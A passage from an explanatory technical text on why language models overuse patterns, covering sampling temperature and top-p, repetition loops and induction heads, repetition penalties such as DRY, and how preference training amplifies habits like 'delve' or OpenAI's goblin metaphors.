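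Temperature and *p* also interact. Chen and Wang show that when *p* is 0.9, a token with a probability of 90% becomes the only candidate. If the program first applies a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 82.3% is enough. Some widely used software applies temperature first and some applies it last, so the same two settings can amplify a pattern by different amounts.

### Why the most probable text is unlike human text

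In their 2019 experiment with GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to each kind of text. The table lists the perplexity, loop rate and Self-BLEU score of each (a higher Self-BLEU score means less variety across texts).

| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
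| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, at *T* = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| Sampling at *T* = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

The model gave human-written tokens an average probability of about 8% (geometric mean), compared with 67% for the tokens that greedy decoding chose. With top-k sampling, lowering the temperature to 0.7 made loops 11 times as common. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, but wider beams loop less largely because they produce shorter texts. Plain sampling instead slightly overuses rare words. Top-p sampling came closest to human text in perplexity.

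A better search for the most probable text would not prevent repetitive loops, because the model assigns them a higher probability than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable but more informative words.

The most probable text also differs from human text for a simpler, statistical reason. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that series has a probability of less than one in 10²², and a typical series has about 40 tails. Text produced by always choosing the most probable next word is similarly untypical of any source whose word choices vary, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. People's avoidance of the obvious may help explain which surprising words they choose, but it isn't needed to explain why the most probable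 text is unlike theirs.

### Gendered pronouns in translation

Decoding can also amplify a gender imbalance. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared sampling with beam search on translations from German to English. They matched the two on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording agrees with a human one. Because beam search raises BLEU so much, they had to stop training the model used with it after a third of one pass through the data, while they fully trained the model used with sampling.

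With sampling, the system reproduced 35% of the uses of "she" in the human translations and 33% of the uses of "her". With beam search, it reproduced 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often, and it never replaced male pronouns with female ones. These figures overstate the effect of search, because a model with so little training may barely have learned when to use "she".

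Roberts and colleagues' tests of fully trained models are a fairer comparison. In translations into English, where male pronouns were more common in the training data, lower temperatures and beam search shifted the balance further towards male pronouns. In translations into German, they shifted it towards "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and was more common than "er" ("he"). This suggests that search favours the more frequent word, rather than male pronouns as such. With sampling at *T* = 1, word frequencies differed from those of human translations about as much as two sets of human translations differ from each other.

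Newer translation systems still lean towards masculine forms, but there is less evidence about the role of decoding. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) had models translate English sentences about people's jobs into Italian, with "they" as the only pronoun. Where the translation showed a gender, Llama 2 used a masculine form in 85% of cases, and a model tuned on translation instructions did so in 75%. The study did not compare decoding methods or measure the same rate in the training data, so these percentages do not measure amplification.

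*ConGA* (2026) also found too many masculine forms at a low temperature and left the effect of higher temperatures open. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 only modestly changed how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, chose feminine pronouns. Neither study covers *T* = 1, where decoding would have no effect of its own.

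### Preferences that remain at a temperature of 1

At *T* = 1, without top-k or top-p, each token appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it in that context. If a pattern is still too frequent, the excess must come from the model's probabilities, the prompt or the text so far, or a poorly matched comparison text, rather than from decoding. The part of an amplification factor due to decoding is the pattern's rate at the setting used divided by its rate at *T* = 1.

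Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured preferences at several temperatures. They gave three instruction-tuned models 490 cue words, asked 100 times per cue for the first words that came to mind, and compared the first answers with those of about 100 people per cue. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand". At *T* = 1, Mistral 7B gave that answer 49% of the time (1.0 times the human rate), Llama 3.1 8B 31% (0.7 times) and Qwen2.5 32B 100% (2.1 times). Since all three models used the same temperature, the differences between them come from the probabilities they assigned to words.

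The table shows the average number of different answers per cue. People gave 38.4.

| Model | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models give more uniform answers, but the three models also differ in developer and training. People's associations only approximate those in the training text, where "beach" and "sand" may occur together at a different rate.

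*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned models with their base models by asking them to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. When they had to answer without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, and OLMo 3 7B Think gave one 69%. In the corresponding base models, no digit exceeded 14%. The excess is measured against the 10% that the prompt asked for, not a frequency in the corpus, but the comparison with base models indicates that most of it arose in post-training. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that in longer text, instruction tuning made the overly random output of base models less random, and the largest tuned models were not random enough.

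Writing style also seems to depend little on the decoding method. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1, in English or Czech. Vocabulary is more sensitive to temperature. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for varied vocabulary by 0.31 to 0.45, depending on the type of task. Raising it from 1 to 2 increased GPT-4o's score by only 0.03 to 0.06.

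### What a higher temperature cannot repair

Raising the temperature above 1 weakens every preference, including the correct ones. Suppose 20 suitable tokens share 99% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 1%. At *T* = 1.2 the unsuitable tokens have 7% between them, and at *T* = 1.5 they have 39%. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* shows mathematically that, in a simplified model of this kind, raising the temperature may at first make the output cover more of what people write, but eventually makes it cover less.

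In the word association task, Mistral at *T* = 2 gave almost as many different answers as people did, but not the same ones. Rodriguez and colleagues scored how popular each answer was among people, in standard deviations above the average for human answers to that cue. People's answers averaged 1.67, while Mistral's average fell from 1.50 at *T* = 1 to 0.63 at *T* = 2.

A strong preference can also persist despite a large increase in temperature. At *T* = 2, the formula lowers the probability of OLMo's most likely digit from 69% to 40%, still four times the requested rate. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 on models that reasoned before answering. The choices became more even at high temperatures but never passed a statistical test for the requested distribution, and at the extremes the models often failed to answer in the required format. A model that reasons first may also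 choose a digit before it writes the answer, and changing the probabilities of the answer token would then have little effect.

Changing the temperature also doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. In the graph task of Pipis and colleagues, the model reached the goal in only 72% of tests at *T* = 1, within a length limit that let a perfect learner succeed almost every time. Some loops persist even under sampling because the repeated text changes the probabilities.

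Changing the probabilities through training can produce more variety than raising the temperature. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write varied stories produced more variety at *T* = 0.8 than an ordinary instruction-tuned version did at *T* = 1.2.

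## How text already written makes its own repetition more likely

Some loops survive random sampling because of self-reinforcement: each time a phrase appears in the text so far, it usually becomes more probable.

### How much one repeat adds

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, fed the model each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

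A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in the random strings. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. It rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

A model that learned its training data perfectly could still show self-reinforcement, even though people rarely repeat a sentence immediately (the rate in Wikitext-103 is about 0.02%). Suppose that one document in 10,000 is repetitive, such as a log file, and each of its sentences has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. In all other documents the chance is 0.01%. Across the corpus, the chance of a repeat is then about 0.02%. After one repeat, however, the probability that the document is repetitive rises from 1 in 10,000 to nearly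 one half, and the chance of another repeat is 43%. After two or more repeats in a row, the chance is 90%.

The numbers are invented, but the curve has the same shape as the measured one. A model can therefore correctly assign a higher probability to repetition in a text that is already repetitive. Models repeat too much when decoding or a small error leads them into such texts more often than people write them. Xu and colleagues did not test how much of the measured rise is correct in this sense.

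Their remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops. They repeat a sentence from the corpus until it fills the model's context, and apply the loss

−log(1 − |*p*ₙ − *λp*ₙ₋₁|)

where *p*ₙ is the probability of a token in copy *n*. The loss is zero when *p*ₙ = *λp*ₙ₋₁. With their setting of *λ* = 0.5, the model learns to make each token half as probable in every new copy. They mixed this training equally with ordinary training, so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where they belong.

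Xu and colleagues report that DITTO reduced repetition without raising perplexity. The method made little difference in a later test by Li and colleagues, even though Huayang Li and Deng Cai worked on both papers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### The circuits that copy

The attention part of a model consists of many units called heads, arranged in layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a kind of head that continues patterns by copying. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat" and later reaches "The cat" again. The copying takes two heads:

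1. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came just before it, so the position of "sat" carries the mark "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions marked "cat", finds "sat" and raises its probability.

This procedure does not depend on what the words mean, which would explain why random strings also reinforce themselves. Researchers detect induction heads using a prefix-matching score. They feed a model a random sequence twice and measure how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence.

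Whether induction heads form depends on repetition within the training texts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics. They varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before in the passage, and reliability is the chance that such a token is followed by the same token as last time. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

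reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If half of all tokens are recurrences, a reliability of 20% is enough, but the required reliability rises to about 37% if only 10% are recurrences and to 89% if 1% are. In a separate experiment with web text, no induction heads formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeated bigram. But repetition alone was not enough. In artificial languages where each token was independent of the one before, the prefix-matching score stayed low even at the highest repetition rates.

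Repeating whole documents has the opposite effect. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest drawn from a small set of texts repeated many times. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats. With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text about as badly as a model half its size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) confirmed this pattern with a newer training setup. At the worst repeat count, a model trained with 10% of its computation on repeated documents did no better than one trained without repeats using two thirds of the computation.

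Repeated texts in the training data harmed copying most. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on 11 consecutive copies of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. When repeated texts made up 3% of the training tokens, the most harmful number of repeats made models copy only as well as models a third of their size, although they predicted ordinary text as well as models only 1.15 times smaller. The prefix-matching score also fell disproportionately. In the worst-affected models, further copies of the paragraph did not make the next one easier to predict, so self-reinforcement had disappeared.

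Hernandez and colleagues suspect that models trained on repeated documents use much of their capacity to memorize them. Repetition within a text thus seems to build the copying circuit, while repeating whole documents can damage it. The results also connect the two sides of the dispute Vera Zúñiga describes over whether the data or the trained network causes loops.

### Loops with different internal causes

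Induction heads do not account for every loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences and decoded greedily. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the looping passage, written out twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so the researchers could compare what happened inside the model in each case.

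After the human text, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start, and many heads each contributed a little. After the copied passage, the probability was low at first and rose sharply at around the second repeat. A few heads contributed most of the effect, while others increasingly counteracted it. Two heads were active in both cases, but after human text they reached full strength only once the loop had completed two cycles. This suggests that something other than the copying circuit can start a loop, with the circuit contributing later.

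With top-p sampling and several repeats already in the prompt, the copied passages usually continued unchanged, while loops that had begun after human text often continued with different wording. Mahaut and Franzon kept only the human openings that had led to loops, and this selection may partly explain the model's high initial confidence.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division between two kinds of loop. One relies on copying heads that develop late in training. The other appears very early in training, when attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identified neurons that become more active as a loop continues, and according to the survey, these often amplify the signal from induction heads.

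Removing the repeated text is a more direct test of the feedback. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that during long loops some attention heads attend almost only to the latest repeated stretch. Models keep a memory of processed tokens, called the KV cache, and some programs save space by discarding the tokens that receive little attention. In a loop, this keeps the repeated text and discards everything else. When the researchers' program detected a loop, it instead deleted most of the repeated stretch from the cache. On prompts designed to cause loops, this reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. The program also deleted some of the older context, so the test did not isolate the effect of removing the repeated text.

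### Entry and persistence

A loop has to start and then keep going. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the two in a study of pruned models, which are models that developers have made smaller by removing parts. They bound the probability of a long loop by

*R* × *ρ*^*ℓ*

where *R* is the probability of entering a loop, *ρ* is the highest probability of staying in it at any one step, and *ℓ* is the number of steps that count as a long loop. Suppose *R* is 20%, *ρ* is 99% and *ℓ* is 100. The bound is 7.3%. Halving the entry risk halves it to 3.7%, but lowering *ρ* by one point, to 98%, reduces it to 2.7%. The formula allows for only one entry, so a text that leaves a loop and enters another has further chances to get stuck.

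Under top-p sampling, *ρ* depends on the escape mass, which is the total probability of the loop-breaking tokens that top-p keeps. If the looping token has 85% probability and the only other token kept has 6%, the chance of staying in the loop is 85/91, or 93%.

To show that loops depend on a few choices at the start, Lee, Park and colleagues found where each loop began in 1,000 outputs, replaced the first two tokens there with other likely ones, and regenerated the rest. The share of looping outputs fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The sampling result is weak evidence, because a new random continuation would usually have avoided the loop anyway. The new tokens did matter in greedy decoding, which would have reproduced the same loop without the change. Even so, 41% of the greedy loops returned in some form, which suggests that the earlier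 context also encouraged looping.

A loop's length is very sensitive to its chance of continuing. If that chance is *Q* at every repeat, a loop contains 1/(1 − *Q*) copies on average, including the first. A 90% chance gives 10 copies and a 99% chance gives 100. *Q* is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in one copy. For a ten-token sentence, *Q* is about 90% if each token has a probability of 99%, and about 99% if each has a probability of 99.9%. Raising each token's probability by less than one percentage point here makes loops about ten times as long, even if loops start no more often.

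Self-reinforcement lengthens loops further because *Q* rises as they continue. Suppose the chance of leaving is 10% at the first repeat and halves at each one after that. About 81% of such loops would never end, even though every token is sampled at random. More generally, Chen and Wang prove that a loop can last forever under plain sampling only if the chances of leaving at each repeat add up to a finite number.

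Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to escape by leaving only the token that continues it as a candidate. Chen and Wang call a loop locked if this happens at every token in it. They repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the context of 11 instruction-tuned models. With *p* = 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repeats, depending on the model. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked after 5 to 71 repeats. None of the passages locked under plain sampling.

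Very long loops can also occur without locking, though. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, 53 of 360 structured outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the developer's recommended settings. At a temperature of 1, the number was 24.

### Loops of ideas

Reasoning models can also repeat the same ideas in different words. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Loops of digits were common in every type of open model. Loops of whole statements were mostly confined to reasoning models. They occurred in 45% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but in no more than 3% from any base or instruction-tuned model tested.

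Duan and colleagues grouped the model's internal states for each sentence into 200 clusters. In one loop that they traced in detail, the model began to cycle through the same clusters before any sentence recurred word for word. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent just before loops and received more of the model's attention. They conclude that the model gets stuck on a problem, keeps retrying and then reinforces its own retries. This fits Pipis and colleagues' finding that models favor easy steps over hard ones, but the evidence about the words is correlational, so they could be a sign of difficulty instead of a cause of the loop.

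### Repetition penalties and how they fail

Many programs counter self-reinforcement by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance.

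A fixed penalty is often too weak. If a looping token has a probability of 99% and none of the other candidates has appeared yet, a presence penalty of 1 lowers it only to 97%, so top-p sampling at 0.9 still excludes every other token. A frequency penalty grows each time the token appears. In Chen and Wang's tests, it removed every lock when it counted tokens across the whole text. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, a common default, more than half of the passages stayed locked in 10 of the 11 models.

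*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) analyses a more basic flaw in the multiplicative repetition penalty. For tokens that have already appeared, the penalty divides positive scores by a number such as 1.3 and multiplies negative ones by it, so its effect depends on where zero falls. But the position of zero is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a repeated token scores 4 and a new one scores 3, the penalty lowers the 4 to 3.1, and the repeated token still scores higher. If the model had scored them 14 and 13, their probabilities would have been the same, but the penalty would have lowered the 14 to 10.8, well below the new token's 13.

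The same setting therefore has different effects on different models. High values also break formats that require repetition. The share of valid outputs in JSON, a data format full of recurring brackets and quotation marks, fell from 97% to 95.5% at a setting of 1.1 and to 23% at 1.3.

A newer method penalizes the continuation of a repeated sequence instead of the reuse of single tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, evaluate this method, known as DRY. If the latest *n* tokens match an earlier stretch of the text, DRY lowers the score of the token that came next in that stretch by

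*λβ*^(*n* − *L*)

Common settings are *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1.75 and *L* = 2, which give a penalty of 1.4 for a match of three tokens and 70 for a match of ten. Matches stop at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks so that the method does not damage formatting. The table shows how often each method let a token extend a match of at least four tokens, averaged over three models.

| Method | Share of tokens that extended a match |
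|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 4.3% |

Random changes to the token scores, applied as often as DRY's penalties, had almost no effect (12.1%), so DRY works because it targets repeated sequences. The margins of error for DRY and the multiplicative penalty overlap. Banning repeated n-grams outright was most effective, but it lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by more than ten points, while DRY left that accuracy almost unchanged.

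On smaller models, Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations often reuse expressions. They also found that DRY can fail to break a loop that has a colon or line break every few words, because the match never grows long enough for a large penalty. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% with a colon after every eight.

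Their solution adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured outputs, this reduced the number with loops from 167 to 34, none of which ran to the length limit. But when users asked for verbatim repetition, success fell from above 90% to about 10%, both with DRY alone and with the added penalty.

### Phrases that recur across conversations

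Self-reinforcement cannot explain why the same stock phrase turns up in thousands of separate conversations. It depends on text already in the context, and a new conversation normally starts without the text of earlier ones. The first use of the phrase in each conversation must therefore come from the model's learned probabilities, the prompt or the decoding method.

Suppose a phrase appears in 50 of 1,000 replies, once in each. If self-reinforcement made the model use it ten times in each of the 50, its count per 1,000 words would rise about tenfold for replies of the same length, but it would still appear in only 50 replies. Repetition penalties don't reduce the number of replies containing the phrase either, since they do nothing until it has appeared. In a long conversation, however, self-reinforcement can spread a phrase to later replies, because each reply is part of the context for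 the next.

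## How preference and reward training raises the rate of a pattern

Post-training can make a model likely to use a stock phrase from the first line of a new conversation. If a pattern slightly raises the scores that answers receive during this training, it can become many times as common, even if it was rare at first.

### From a score to a frequency

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

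1. Developers train a base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The second step usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

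exp(*r*_A) ÷ [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)]

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The third step maximizes

average reward − *β* × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability ÷ old probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. The setting *β* determines how heavily training penalizes drift.

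At the maximum, *r* − *β* log(new ÷ old) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* ÷ *β*)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs but has the same ideal result.

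Suppose every answer with a habit scores Δ higher than every answer without it. Under the formula, the odds of the habit then rise by a factor of exp(Δ/*β*). A habit in 1% of answers has odds of 1/99. If Δ is three times *β*, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, to about 0.20, and the habit appears in 17% of answers. The table shows the new share for other cases.

| Starting share | Advantage of *β* | Advantage of 3*β* | Advantage of 5*β* |
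|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |

The odds ratio is the same for every row in a column, so how strongly training favours a habit doesn't depend on its starting frequency. The amplification factor is largest for rare habits, because a common habit's probability can't be multiplied by much without exceeding 1. With an advantage of 5*β*, the factor is about 146 for the first row and 2 for the last. A habit with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models give almost everything some probability.

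Developers may also repeat the procedure, using the trained model as the starting point for the next round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds have the same ideal result as one round with *β* divided by *k*. Three rounds with an advantage of only *β* would raise the habit's rate from 1% to 2.7%, then 7%, then 17%.

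Real training only approximates this ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small *β* pushes it towards a few high-scoring answers, so its answers can lose more variety than the formula implies.

An experiment with simulated raters supports the idea that preference training passes raters' biases on to a model. In *BA-DPO* (2026), 60 simulated raters with known biases voted on pairs of signed answers. The starting model signed with names from each group equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training. Models trained with DPO acquired the raters' shared bias in every setting tested.

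### Do raters prefer familiar wording?

If raters like familiar text, reward training will favour whatever the base model already finds probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

*r* = true usefulness + *α* × log(old probability)

where *α* is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(true usefulness ÷ *β*)

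Only the first part affects the relative probabilities of equally useful answers. It works like a low sampling temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. If *α* equals *β*, the exponent is 2, and two equally useful jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical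 than its rival.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but familiarity may not explain it. Raters may instead have preferred clear, well-organized writing, which is also easier to predict, and answers rated equally correct can still differ in clarity. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. Those pairs were not matched on correctness, and the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

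The measured bias is also weaker than it looks in the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an *α* of 0.57 therefore becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003, in the formula. If *β* is 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, not 6.7. For a 20-token joke, it is 1.29. Typicality bias of this size could noticeably narrow the range of a model's jokes but would hardly affect its essays, unless *β* were much smaller.

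Other stages of post-training also narrow a model's writing. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came before preference training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose most of their variety in SFT and others in DPO, and that some models write more varied text than their target.

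The example answers used in SFT can contain a pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) compared two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at the same training stages. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the researchers measured how predictable the stories were to the other family's base model. OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token after SFT than those of its base model, and 7.0% less surprising after DPO. Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising after SFT and 24.0% after DPO. In both families, preference training with DPO made the stories no more predictable to the outside model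 than SFT had.

Preference training did bring the stories closer to the OLMo-2 family's own style. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the surprise of each story under OLMo-2's final version and subtracted its surprise under the base model. The difference was −0.12 for stories written after SFT and −0.57 for those written after DPO, so the later stories were much more predictable to the final model, relative to the base model. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the DPO version and the final version are nearly the same model. Even so, the two measurements suggest that preference training can move a model towards a particular style without moving it towards common text.

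Developers increasingly use models instead of people as raters, so it matters whether post-trained models also prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each base and trained model choose the better story in 200 pairs from the other model family. No trained model preferred the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. The experiment covers only small models and one kind of writing.

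### Testing the explanation for "delve"

Juzek and Ward tested whether human feedback explains why language models overuse particular words. In their first study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they identified 21 words that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT used more often than people did.

They looked for the words in scientific abstracts, news, Wikipedia and samples of English from different countries, and none of these sources used them nearly as often as ChatGPT does. They also found no support for the popular idea that "delve" came from Nigerian English. ChatGPT's training data is secret, so these results make the corpus a less likely explanation but don't rule it out.

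Next they compared two versions of Llama 2, using scores that are higher for text the model finds harder to predict. The base version's scores for ChatGPT's abstracts and human ones were nearly the same, at 1.63 and 1.62. The chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and training on human feedback, had a lower score for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human ones, at 0.89 against 1.05. Post-training had made this kind of text more predictable to the model, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of human feedback from the rest of post-training, or the effect of the 21 words from other features of the abstracts.

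In the third test, Juzek and Ward showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with several of the words and one with none, and asked which they preferred. The 607 usable ratings showed no overall preference (*p* = 0.17). When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants already associated the word with AI. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to include specific words had made some of the abstracts worse.

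Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided both problems. They first compared how often the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B used each word when continuing biomedical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 84 times as often, though the base version used it only once or twice. They scored every word by its relative increase.

The tuned version then wrote 500 abstracts from keywords for each of 50 papers. The prompts did not ask for any particular word. Juzek and Ward removed abstracts that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 notorious words. For each paper, they paired the remaining abstracts with the highest and lowest total scores, then kept the 30 pairs that differed most.

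The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", they preferred it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

Juzek and Ward report that the overall preference is highly significant, but the test they relied on treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but the *z* value they report for it compares the win rate with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if there were no preference. That *z* value implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of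 roughly 49% to 55%. The results are therefore compatible with either a small preference or no preference.

A preference this small could still matter. Under the rule that links scores to choices, a win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward advantage of log(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. The ideal result then multiplies the odds of the preferred kind of text by 2.6 with a *β* of 0.1, and by 6.8 with a *β* of 0.05. However, the raters were choosing between whole abstracts that differed in many words, so these figures don't apply to any single word. "Nuanced" is especially hard to explain this way, because its use increased most but the raters tended to reject abstracts that contained it. Perhaps the word had become a sign of AI writing by the time of the experiment, as "delve" had.

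Juzek and Ward leave open why raters might like such words. Hurried raters could take them as a sign of quality, or younger people could prefer words that were already spreading. Other features of the abstracts, such as sentence structure, could also have influenced raters' choices.

### The goblin habit

The best-documented case of a reward spreading a word comes from OpenAI, which could inspect its own training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

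OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention creatures a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both increases are relative to earlier ChatGPT output, not to the training corpus. They did not seem alarming at the time.

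A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and avoid self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average.

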